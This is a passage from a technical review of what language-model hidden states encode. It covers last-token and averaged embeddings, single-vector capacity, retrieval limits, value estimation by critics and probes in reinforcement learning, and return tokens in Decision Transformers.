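They repeated this in two other domains. For mathematics and science problems, the reference vectors came from the correct written solutions. For 1,024 proteins, the language model received only the protein's name, and the reference vectors came from ESM-3, a model of protein structure. Mixtures won in both. (They present these results as plots, so only the captions have exact figures.)

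Wang and colleagues conclude that different positions hold complementary information, but the mixtures can be explained equally well if averaging cancels information about individual words and keeps the topic they share. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state represents the topic and the second represents the current word, and two positions have the states (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both contain the whole topic, but their dot products with the vectors of other texts depend mostly on the second entry. The average, (1, 0), contains only the topic, so averaging would help even though neither position holds anything about the topic that the other lacks.

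Their controls are consistent with both explanations. Averaging stopped helping when they paired captions with the wrong images, so it doesn't simply raise the score of unrelated vectors, but it could still remove word-specific content from states that share a topic. Mixing three separately generated texts for the same caption also helped, as we would expect under either explanation. A better test would be to train the same probe on single positions and on the average, since a trained classifier almost closed the gap between BERT's classification token and the average of its states.

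When Wang and colleagues shuffled the generated words and ran the model on the result, agreement with the images fell but stayed above chance. So the average partly captures which words the text contains, regardless of their order.

### Training a final token to hold the text

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for summarizing the text at the last position. *ReverseEOL* (2026) notes that the state there is biased towards predicting the next token. After "The lighthouse stood on a", for example, that state mainly has to help predict a word such as "cliff".

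One remedy is to prompt the model so that the next token summarizes the text. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes PromptEOL, a method that puts the text into a prompt ending with "means in one word:" and uses the state at the last position as the text's vector. To predict that word, the model has to gather the text's meaning at that position. The method gives usable vectors without any training.

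Text-embedding models go further and train the last position for the job. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, started from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and kept the causal mask. They add an end-of-sequence token to every text and use the last layer's hidden state at that token as the embedding, with up to 4,096 numbers. In simplified form, the training loss for a query $q$, a relevant document $d^+$ and irrelevant documents $d^-$ is

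$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{d^-} e^{s(q,d^-)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With $\tau = 0.1$, a relevant document at 0.8 and one irrelevant document at 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If the irrelevant document moves to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.02. The loss depends on nothing but the state at the final token, so anything that helps to match queries with documents has to reach that token. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 150 million synthetic pairs of texts and then on a smaller set that included about 12 million of the best ones.

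Recent models still use this design. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a search model for Persian, keeps the Qwen3 Embedding architecture, and *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026), a model for online shops, also uses the state at an added end-of-sequence token. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026), which trains language models to recommend products and other items, found that the final token worked better than the average.

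Wang and colleagues found the opposite, but the recommendation model learned to collect a text's content at its final token, while Qwen3-14B learned only to continue the text. A good embedding at an end-of-sequence token is therefore no evidence that an ordinary language model summarises a text at its last position.

### Room for 1,568 tokens

Even with training, a vector with a fixed number of entries might be too small for a long text. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so specifying one token takes about 17 bits and specifying 1,568 tokens takes about 26,700 bits. At 16 bits per entry, its 4,096-entry vectors have 65,536 bits, enough for about 3,860 tokens.

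In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a vector's capacity a model can use. They placed one adjustable vector before a text and kept the model's weights fixed. They then adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps until the model could predict each next token from the vector and the preceding text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens, with 99% correct predictions as the threshold for success.

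The vector doesn't have to store everything, because the model can predict much of an English text. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removes. It removed about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, although only 792 tokens of random words fitted in it. These similar amounts are only about 7% of the vector's theoretical capacity of 65,536 bits.

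Their test also gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, let the model write freely from such vectors and found that it reproduced only about 40% of the tokens on average. One early mistake often ruined the rest. They then built up the text one token at a time, adding the next only when the model reproduced everything so far without error. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages averaging 1,438 tokens perfectly from one vector, so the original estimate of capacity was roughly right.

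These vectors are very different from the hidden states a model computes when it processes a text. An optimiser searches for each vector using the complete text, and may take 10 to 20 minutes for a long passage. In a normal run, the model computes each hidden state once, using weights that have to work for every text. Kuratov and colleagues also found that repeated searches for the same text often give vectors that are no more similar than vectors for different texts. The vectors would therefore be useless for finding similar documents.

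A single vector for a whole text may not even work as a summary for the model that reads it. Tarasov and colleagues placed a passage's vector in front of the passage itself and asked Llama-3.1-8B to choose the right continuation from four. Accuracy fell from 62% to about 41%, although the full passage was still there. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored normal accuracy but left the model unable to reproduce the text. The researchers call this brittle steering, meaning that the vector pushes the model into writing a particular text without giving it content it can use for anything else.

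The capacity also depends on the model that unpacks the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers, briefly retrained it and repeated the search. One layer could unpack 119 tokens, eight layers 625, and the whole model 774. The number of bits in a hidden state is therefore only an upper limit on what later layers could extract from it.

### Always different, but sometimes too close

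A normal run might still preserve the whole text in some form. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at the last position. They treat the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. For the usual smooth components, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. It can't be zero for all weights, because some weights make the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly initialized weights have zero probability of being in the measure-zero set, and they show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it.

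They also compared the last states of 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, far above their threshold of 0.000001 for counting two states as the same.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe's failure can't be due to missing information. But a unique vector can identify a text without making its content easy to read. Their method for recovering a prompt needs the hidden states at all positions. It tries tokens at the first position until the state matches, then moves to the second, and so on. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a model as invertible only if someone can find a working inversion function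 in practice.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, seem to have proved that the change in the last state from repeating a sequence's last token approaches zero as the sequence gets longer (assuming that the influence of position fades with distance). Suppose an attention head averages evenly over a 0 followed by ten 1s. Its output is 0.909, and another 1 raises it to 0.917. After a hundred 1s, another 1 raises the output by only 0.0001. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format that has steps of about 0.004 in this range, so the difference is lost in rounding.

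In Gemma 7B, the states for sequences of 1s became nearly impossible to tell apart at a length of about 50. With varied digits, this happened at a greater length. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Punctuation can therefore help preserve information by breaking up repetition, whether or not it stores a summary.

The two theorems are compatible because the first is about exact numbers and the second is about the size of the difference. As an analogy, suppose a text with $a$ copies of one word and $b$ of another is encoded as $a + b\sqrt{2}$. Different counts always give different codes because $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational. But seven copies of the first word give 7 and five copies of the second give about 7.07, which become identical when rounded to whole numbers. The five billion comparisons don't contradict Barbero and colleagues either, since ordinary prompts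 rarely consist of one repeated token. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) supports this reading, as it reports no identical last states in Llama-3 or Qwen models but finds that the pairs hardest to tell apart move closer together with longer prompts and coarser rounding.

### What one vector per document cannot do

A search system needs more than a distinct vector for each document, because it returns the $k$ documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's vector. For every query, these must be the right documents. If $k = 2$ and four document vectors of equal length point north, east, south and west, a query vector pointing north-east returns the north and east documents. No query can return north and south together, because a vector that points towards one points away from the other. This arrangement therefore allows only four of the six possible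 pairs.

More dimensions allow more combinations. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how many dimensions $d$ a system needs to return every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$. If every relevant document has to score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every irrelevant one, then

$$d \geq \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}.$$

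The number of dimensions $d$ limits how many different sets of documents a search can return, because queries for different sets must point in directions at least $2\gamma$ apart and only a limited number of such directions fit into $d$ dimensions. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a million documents, being able to return every possible set of 100 requires at least 425 dimensions, and every possible set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. The largest common embeddings have about 4,096 dimensions. But real users will never ask for most of these sets, so a search system can be useful without meeting the bound.

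To test real models, Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. The best embedding models ranked fewer than 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100. In a version with only 46 descriptions, the best model still ranked fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received all 46 descriptions as text, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

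The theoretical limit doesn't explain the models' poor results on the small version. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly for these questions, 12 dimensions were enough, and the models they tested have 1,024 or more. The cause must be something about how the models produce their embeddings. It isn't just unfamiliar text, because training on similar examples hardly helped.

The capacity results look contradictory only if one ignores where each vector comes from and what has to read it.

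| Study | Vector | How it is read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuratov and colleagues | found by a search for one text | by a whole language model | can reproduce 1,568 tokens |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | last state of a normal run | by exact comparison | differs for every prompt |
| Barbero and colleagues | last state of a normal run | with rounded numbers | can be the same for long, repetitive prompts |
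| Weller and colleagues | trained embedding | by one dot product with a query | cannot support every set of results |

A more capable reader can't recover details that the embedding has already lost. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, trained a small language model to answer questions about an image from a single embedding of it. Across seven embedding models, the scores were between 28 and 33 out of 100, compared with 84 for a model given the image itself. Details of text in photographs and documents were especially hard to recover. When the embedding model received the question together with the image, the best score rose to 66. The embedding was no longer than before, so the improvement must have come from its contents, which could have been little more than the answer.

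## Expected return read from a token in language models

An expected return is a single number, so one vector might hold it even if it can't hold every detail of a text. Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning often estimate the return from the hidden state at a token. These estimates are often poor, and the cause could be what information the hidden state contains, how it is read or how the readout was trained.

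### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model, called the policy, so that its actions earn more reward. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and each action adds one token. A reward is a number the model receives for an action. On mathematics problems, the model usually receives a single reward after the last token, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

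The return at a token is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the response. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, write it as

$$R_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at token $j$, $T$ is the last token, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return that the current policy would get from there on average:

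$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t].$$

With no discounting and a single final reward of 0 or 1, the value is the probability that the response will turn out correct.

Suppose a model makes a wrong step halfway through a solution and ends with a wrong answer. The only reward is for the final answer and is 0, so the return is 0 at every token. But if 60% of continuations from just before the wrong step would succeed, and only 10% from just after it, the value (the expected return) falls from 0.6 to 0.1 at that step.

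A hidden state can support an estimate of the value, but it can't contain a return that depends on tokens the model hasn't sampled yet. If the model continues the same half-finished solution twice and only one continuation is correct, the returns are 1 and 0, but the hidden state where the two split is identical, so no readout of it could give both returns. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, prove a similar result for the highest value that a response will still reach: a function of the text so far can recover it exactly only if that text already determines it. At the last token, nothing is left to sample, so a readout of the hidden state could in principle recover the return.

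Researchers can train a probe on returns and get values, which are expected returns. If six in ten continuations succeed, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.6. Subhnil and colleagues show that the best possible probe trained on final outcomes gives the value if the hidden states keep everything in the text so far that bears on the outcome. Otherwise, the probe gives an average over the texts it can't tell apart.

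### One score at the end or one at every token

A reward model scores finished responses, often because no program can check them. It is usually a language model with a linear layer on the hidden state at the last token, the same position that many text embeddings use. Researchers typically train it on pairs of responses of which people preferred one, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}),$$

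where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Because this training uses only the last position, it doesn't determine what the same layer would output at earlier tokens.

A critic is normally a separate language model trained alongside the policy. It estimates the value at every token, usually with a linear value head, $v_t = w \cdot h_t + b$. Its target at each token is the return, so in the example above the target is 0 both before and after the wrong step. The critic can learn that the two states differ in value only by training on many other responses.

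Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, uses the critic to set how strongly each token is encouraged or discouraged. The setting λ controls how much PPO relies on the critic. With λ = 1, a token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's value estimate before the token. With λ = 0, it is the change in that estimate from one token to the next. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic, so it samples several responses to a prompt, compares their rewards, and gives every token in a response the same credit. If two of four responses are correct, for instance, it gives +1 to every token in those two and −1 to every token in the others.

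| | Tokens before the wrong step | The wrong step | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value just before the token | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Credit in GRPO | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Credit in PPO with λ = 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Credit in PPO with λ = 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

(The table treats the wrong step as one token and leaves out the last token, where the value falls from 0.1 to 0.) Only λ = 0 with an accurate critic singles out the wrong step.

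Asadulaev and colleagues argue that training without a critic still produces information about value. Under simplifying assumptions, the signal sent back through the network during training estimates how the value would change if the state changed slightly. This signal exists only while the weights are being updated, so it isn't evidence that a hidden state holds the value when the model generates text.

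### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the value in the policy's own hidden states. Their value probe is a small network with 1,024 hidden units that reads the state at one token in one layer. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one instead of with the final reward. The error at token $t$ is

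$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}),$$

and the error at the end is the final reward minus the last prediction. With $\gamma$ close to 1, a fall from 0.6 to 0.1 gives an error of about −0.5. Minimising the squared errors ties the last prediction to the reward and every earlier prediction to the one after it.

Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe predicted success about as well from fewer than 1% of the hidden state's entries as from all of them. They call these few entries value neurons. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1% is about 36 of the hidden state's 3,584 entries. The other entries may also hold the same information.

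To test whether the model needs the value neurons, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The intact model scored 75.2%. Wanda is a method for finding the most important parts of a network.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random entries zeroed | Entries chosen by Wanda zeroed |
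|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The damage from zeroing these 36 entries is striking, but it doesn't show that the model uses them as an estimate of value. Many computations could depend on the same entries, and zeroing them may add a false signal instead of removing a real one. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They note that the chosen entries may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and that training the probe on other responses might yield different ones.

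They also found that zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 16 to 40 points on three reasoning benchmarks but changed it by only +3.6 and −3.0 points on two tests of factual recall. They take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward. I find this unconvincing, because a recalled fact can be right or wrong too, so its expected reward matters just as much. A simpler explanation is that reasoning takes many more tokens, which gives small errors time to build up. A more informative test would be to raise or lower the predicted value without damaging the rest of the state, and see whether the model changes its behaviour, for example by checking its work more often.

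### Expected success or a hard question

The value neurons predict success only moderately well at the end of the prompt. Xu and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons averaged 0.67, a linear probe on the full hidden state 0.60, and question length alone 0.62. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted success better than the value neurons on both benchmarks (0.77 against 0.71, and 0.65 against 0.63).

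Before the model writes anything, its expected return is its success rate on the question, which is how easy the question is for that model. A probe that detects difficulty at this position is therefore also detecting expected return, unless it relies on a crude sign of difficulty such as length.

Studies disagree about how much the hidden state adds beyond that. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that activations before the response predicted a model's own failures better than human ratings of difficulty did. In GPT-OSS-20B, difficulty for humans and difficulty for the model diverged as the model reasoned for longer. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a difficulty probe detects more than the model's uncertainty about the next token. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), however, hidden states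 predicted correctness better than features of the prompt did by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

The value can change as the model writes, even though the question stays the same. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) explains why a good overall score doesn't show that a probe detects these changes. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%. A probe that outputs 0.9 for every attempt at the first and 0.1 for every attempt at the second scores 0.90 over equal numbers of attempts at both. Within either problem it scores 0.5, because it gives successes and failures the same number.

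Bulut tested this on 128 mathematics problems with 256 responses each from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens scored 0.849 across problems. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, it scored 0.496 among responses to the same problem and stayed near chance at every position tested up to token 512. In a larger collection of 192,000 responses by DeepSeek-R1, a predictor that used only whether other attempts at the same problem had succeeded reached 0.873.

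The result at four tokens is weak evidence about whether hidden states can hold the value. Four tokens rarely change the chance of success, so even a perfect estimate would barely distinguish attempts at the same problem. The results at later positions are more informative, although 512 tokens can still be early in a long chain of reasoning.

The score across problems also fell quickly, reaching about 0.55 by token 32 and staying there. The state at the newest tokens therefore seems to lose most of the information about difficulty that a linear probe can decode. The model could still get this information by attending to the prompt.

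The hidden states do contain some information about the particular attempt. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, the score within a problem was at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Most of the signal came from three problems with few failures. In two of them, the failed responses were much shorter than the successful ones, so the probe may have detected that the model was about to skip the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also finds that early hidden states can separate right from wrong answers to the same question, although they add little information beyond question difficulty when comparing answers across questions.

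### Critics that miss a wrong step

A critic has an advantage over these probes because training can change its whole network, not just the readout. Even so, *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reported that critics often estimated expected return poorly and barely beat chance at comparing alternative steps. VinePPO has the policy write several continuations from an intermediate point and uses the share that succeed as the value estimate, instead of reading the value from a hidden state. This estimate is unbiased, and training with it outperformed PPO on two sets of mathematics problems.

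*TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports the same weakness. In one example, the model correctly writes that sin² x = 0 when a = 0, then wrongly concludes that x = 0 is the only solution. The value estimated from sampled continuations fell by 0.992 between these two steps, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

To see how common such errors are, they compared the critic with 128 sampled continuations at each of nine points in a response. They checked only whether the critic correctly predicted a rise or a fall from one point to the next, which it did in 50.34% of cases early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than chance.

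Even a perfect critic would score below 100% on this test. When the true value is 0.5, an estimate from 128 continuations has a standard error of about 0.04, so small changes can appear to go the wrong way. But accuracy remained near 50% when Wang and colleagues kept only changes that were large compared with this noise, so the noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the low accuracy.

### Spreading the estimate over positions

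Wang and colleagues propose a different readout, based on how a probability changes with new evidence. The log-odds of a value $V$ are $\log(V/(1-V))$. When the model adds a token, they change by

$$\log \frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{token} \mid \text{failure})},$$

where both probabilities are for the next token after the same text. In the earlier example, the log-odds before the wrong step are 0.41. If that step is 13.5 times as likely in continuations that fail as in those that succeed, the log-odds fall by 2.60 to −2.20, which corresponds to a value of 0.1.

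Their critic therefore outputs one number at each position, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\right).$$

Each position contributes one change to the estimate, so no single hidden state has to hold it. An ordinary critic could in principle add up these changes through attention, but with the new readout it doesn't have to learn to do so.

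In a test with a fixed policy and the same loss, the new readout predicted the direction of change correctly in 52.7% of cases, versus 50.7% for the ordinary one. For changes that were large relative to the noise, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. The improvement is real but small, so the readout explains at most a small part of the problem in this setting.

Training policies with the new critic raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains are surprisingly large for a critic that still often gets the direction wrong. Part of the improvement may come from keeping predictions between 0 and 1, which an ordinary linear head doesn't do. With λ = 1, a linear head that predicts −0.1 for a failed response gives that response's tokens positive credit. An ordinary critic with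 bounded predictions and the new loss also improved on standard PPO, but by less than the cumulative readout.

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changes the value, using the average hidden state over all the paragraph's tokens. They call the hidden-state entries this probe relies on dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. In one model, the probe's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with measured changes above 0.3. When they used the probe to choose among four candidates for each paragraph, average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

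The correlation is hard to interpret as a reading of the state at that point in the text. Before averaging, each entry was rescaled by its mean and spread over the whole response, so the input for an early paragraph depended slightly on later text. Averaging over a paragraph also doesn't show whether the paragraph's last token, or a full stop within it, would have worked equally well.

Another possibility is to divide a reward model's final score among the earlier tokens according to how much attention they receive from the last one. Each token would then get a share of the score for one finished response, not an estimate of expected return. Attention weights also don't reliably show what a position contributes.

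### Showing the critic other attempts

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the estimate at a single position but gives the critic up to 32 other responses to the same problem, each with its reward, before the response it judges. The critic needs no new value head because it uses the language model's existing scores for a few output tokens to represent the probability of success.

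The table gives the average squared error of the critic's predictions, measured by sampling eight continuations from each of nine points in 16 responses.

| Part of the response | Standard critic | Critic that also receives other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the middle of a response, the standard critic did worse than always predicting 0.5, which gives a squared error of at most 0.25. The errors are smallest near the end, where the text already determines most of the outcome.

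The average reward of the other attempts directly estimates the value at the start, and their content shows what the policy tends to do on this problem. Providing only the correct answer helped less than providing these attempts. An answer lets the critic check a finished solution but doesn't show how the policy would continue a half-finished one.

The critic must not receive both the response it is judging and that response's reward. When Manvi and colleagues included both, the critic learned to output the return. Its training error fell to zero, and its predictions had no correlation with the estimates of the critic that received other attempts. A hidden state can't contain a future return unless the input includes the outcome, as it did here. Such a critic is useless for training, because with λ = 1 the reward minus the predicted value is zero at every token.

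More accurate values made a large difference when training depended on them. The next table shows a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after brief training. The model started at 9.5%.

| Critic | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| With other attempts | 16.6% | 29.3% |

With λ = 0.99, credit comes mostly from the final reward, and the better critic does not help on this benchmark. With λ = 0, credit comes entirely from changes in the estimated value, and the standard critic is too inaccurate to help much.

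### Hidden state, readout or training

Manvi and colleagues conclude that critics mainly lack information. They also took the estimates of the critic that was given the other attempts and trained critics without those attempts to reproduce them. Using these estimates as training targets removes the randomness of single outcomes. The new critics' estimates still matched only partly, with a correlation of 0.57 for critics given no extra information and 0.70 for critics given the correct answer, so noisy targets do not fully explain the critics' errors.

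The text so far and the policy's weights completely determine the expected return. The last hidden state differs for almost every text, so it could in principle identify the right value. But computing that value may require working out how the policy would continue, and one pass through a network can't simulate hundreds of continuations. The most likely failure is that the critic never computes an accurate value, in which case a better readout wouldn't help.

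A probe's training also matters. Subhnil and colleagues found this by reading the same hidden states with different probes. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and sampled continuations from points throughout each failed solution. In some solutions the model could still have recovered at every point they tested, while in others it could have succeeded until one step left it no realistic chance.

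A probe trained on final outcomes was well calibrated overall. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, at the end of the solution, it gave at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of solutions that one step had ruined and to 47% of those that were recoverable throughout. It scored a ruined solution above a recoverable one 76% of the time, compared with 40% for a second probe trained partly on success rates from the sampled continuations. Either ranking can therefore be read from the hidden states, depending on the probe. The probes also differed in their attention masks and training schedules, so their training labels may not fully explain the difference in rankings.

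A probe trained on sampled success rates still had a higher average absolute error than always predicting zero. When most success rates are low, even a perfect probe can do worse than this baseline. For example, if the true rate is 0.05 and researchers estimate it from eight sampled continuations, a probe that outputs exactly 0.05 has an average error of 0.066 against the estimate, while always predicting zero has an average error of 0.05.

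The same probe was also worse at finding the step that ruins a solution than a rule that always guesses a point late in the solution. No single probe that Subhnil and colleagues tested beat this rule. Averaging the outputs of five probes beat it under one of the two training settings, so the hidden states seem to hold some information about where a solution fails.

Two flaws make these negative results less conclusive. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, and for about half of the solutions, the state meant to represent the last step came from an earlier one. If the step that ruined the solution came after that position, the probe could not have detected it. Researchers could separate the effect of training from the limits of the hidden state by reading the correct positions, keeping the probe's design fixed and changing only its labels.

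## Return as an input token in Decision Transformers

A critic that receives a response's reward in its input simply learns to output the return. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, deliberately includes the return of each recorded episode in its input, but it learns to predict the actions instead. The designers put the return at one position, so the remaining question is whether the model uses it.

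### A recorded outcome that becomes a request

A Decision Transformer learns from recorded episodes, for example of a simulated robot or a video game. Each step supplies a return-to-go token, a state token and an action token. The return-to-go is the undiscounted sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode. If the rewards in an episode are 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2.

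| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-to-go token | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward after the action | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The full input is 3, first state, first action, 2, second state, second action, 2, third state, third action. The model predicts each action from the hidden state at the state token just before it. The return can therefore affect the action only if attention moves information about it from the return token to the state token.

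When the trained model acts, no recorded outcome exists yet, so the user chooses a target return, such as 3. After each action, the program subtracts the reward received from the target. If the first action earns 2, the next return token is 1. If the total reward exceeds the original target, the token becomes negative.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what a perfectly trained model would do. In state $s$, with a return token of $g$, it chooses action $a$ with probability

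$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the probability that the recorded agent took that action, and the fraction compares how often the return $g$ followed that action with how often it occurred overall. Suppose the agent went left and right equally often, and a return of 3 followed 60% of left turns and 20% of right turns, or 40% overall. The model then goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75. If a return of 3 had followed both turns equally often, the fraction would be 1 and the token would make no difference. So a model that ignores its return token may simply have learned from data in which the return says little about the action.

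### Predicting the return at the key and the door

Chen's team also tested whether a transformer can work out the return from events. In their Key-to-Door game, the agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door. It earns a reward for reaching the door only if it collected the key. The team trained a variant of the Decision Transformer that predicts return tokens as well as actions, including the first return token, which the user supplies to an ordinary Decision Transformer.

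The variant's return estimates changed when the agent collected the key or reached the door, as accurate estimates should, and the variant attended to those events. If half of all agents collect the key and 40% of those reach the door, the expected return is 0.2 at the start, 0.4 after collecting the key, 0 after missing it, and 1 at the door.

The changing estimates are better evidence than the attention because they show that information about the events reached the prediction. But this variant acts as a critic, so its success doesn't show whether an ordinary Decision Transformer uses the return it receives as input.

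### Requested and achieved returns

The simplest way to test the return token's effect is to change it and see what the model does. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, requested several returns from a model trained on recordings of Ant, a simulated walking robot. The return-to-go, which is the requested return minus the reward earned so far, fell in an almost straight line and ended far below zero for every target. The robot earned much more than requested and didn't slow down as the return-to-go shrank.

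They measured the gap on 12 datasets from four robots. For each dataset, they requested seven evenly spaced returns, from near the bottom of the recorded range to near the top, and rescaled these to run from 0 to 100. The table gives the average difference between the requested and achieved returns for each type of data. The last column is for their model, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT).

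| Source of the recordings | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| An agent at many stages of learning | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| A mediocre agent and an expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| A mediocre agent only | 28.5 | 20.0 |

A model that ignored the requested return would do best by always achieving 50, which gives an average error of 28.6 over the seven targets. The Decision Transformer had a lower error on 10 of the 12 datasets, including the Ant data on which it overshot badly (an error of 23.2). It therefore seems to make some use of the return token on most datasets, although a few of the differences are within the noise.

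Errors were largest when all the recordings came from one mediocre agent. Judging from the formula, this may be because differences in return between one agent's episodes depend more on chance than on its choices, so the return token does little to help the model predict actions. The recorded returns also span a narrower range in such data, so the same error appears larger after rescaling.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, requested returns across the benchmark's whole range and found that the request hardly affected the returns achieved by models for the running robot HalfCheetah. On two of the three HalfCheetah datasets, the Decision Transformer's root-mean-square error was 29 and 31. If the requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that achieves the same return whatever the request would have an error of at least about 29. However, many of these requests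 were probably for returns that rarely or never appear in the datasets, so a model could read the token correctly and still be unable to achieve the return.

### Little attention, but some influence

Tanaka and colleagues attribute the gap to attention. In the first layer of the model trained on the Ant data, the state token used to predict the action attended mostly to other state tokens and very little to return tokens. They conclude that information about the return nearly vanishes.

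This goes further than the evidence allows. A small attention weight can still carry an important signal, and later layers may attend to the return more. *Decision ConvFormer* (2023) replaces attention with fixed filters that mix nearby tokens the same way for every input. In comparisons by Tanaka and colleagues and by Yang and Zhang, it followed requests slightly better on average than the Decision Transformer. A return can therefore influence actions without attention weights that adapt to the input.

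Joseph Bloom's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* gives a clearer example of the return token's influence. Bloom trained a three-layer Decision Transformer on a game in which the agent sees either a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object. The model went to the matching object when the return token was set to 0.90 and to the wrong one when it was set to 0.

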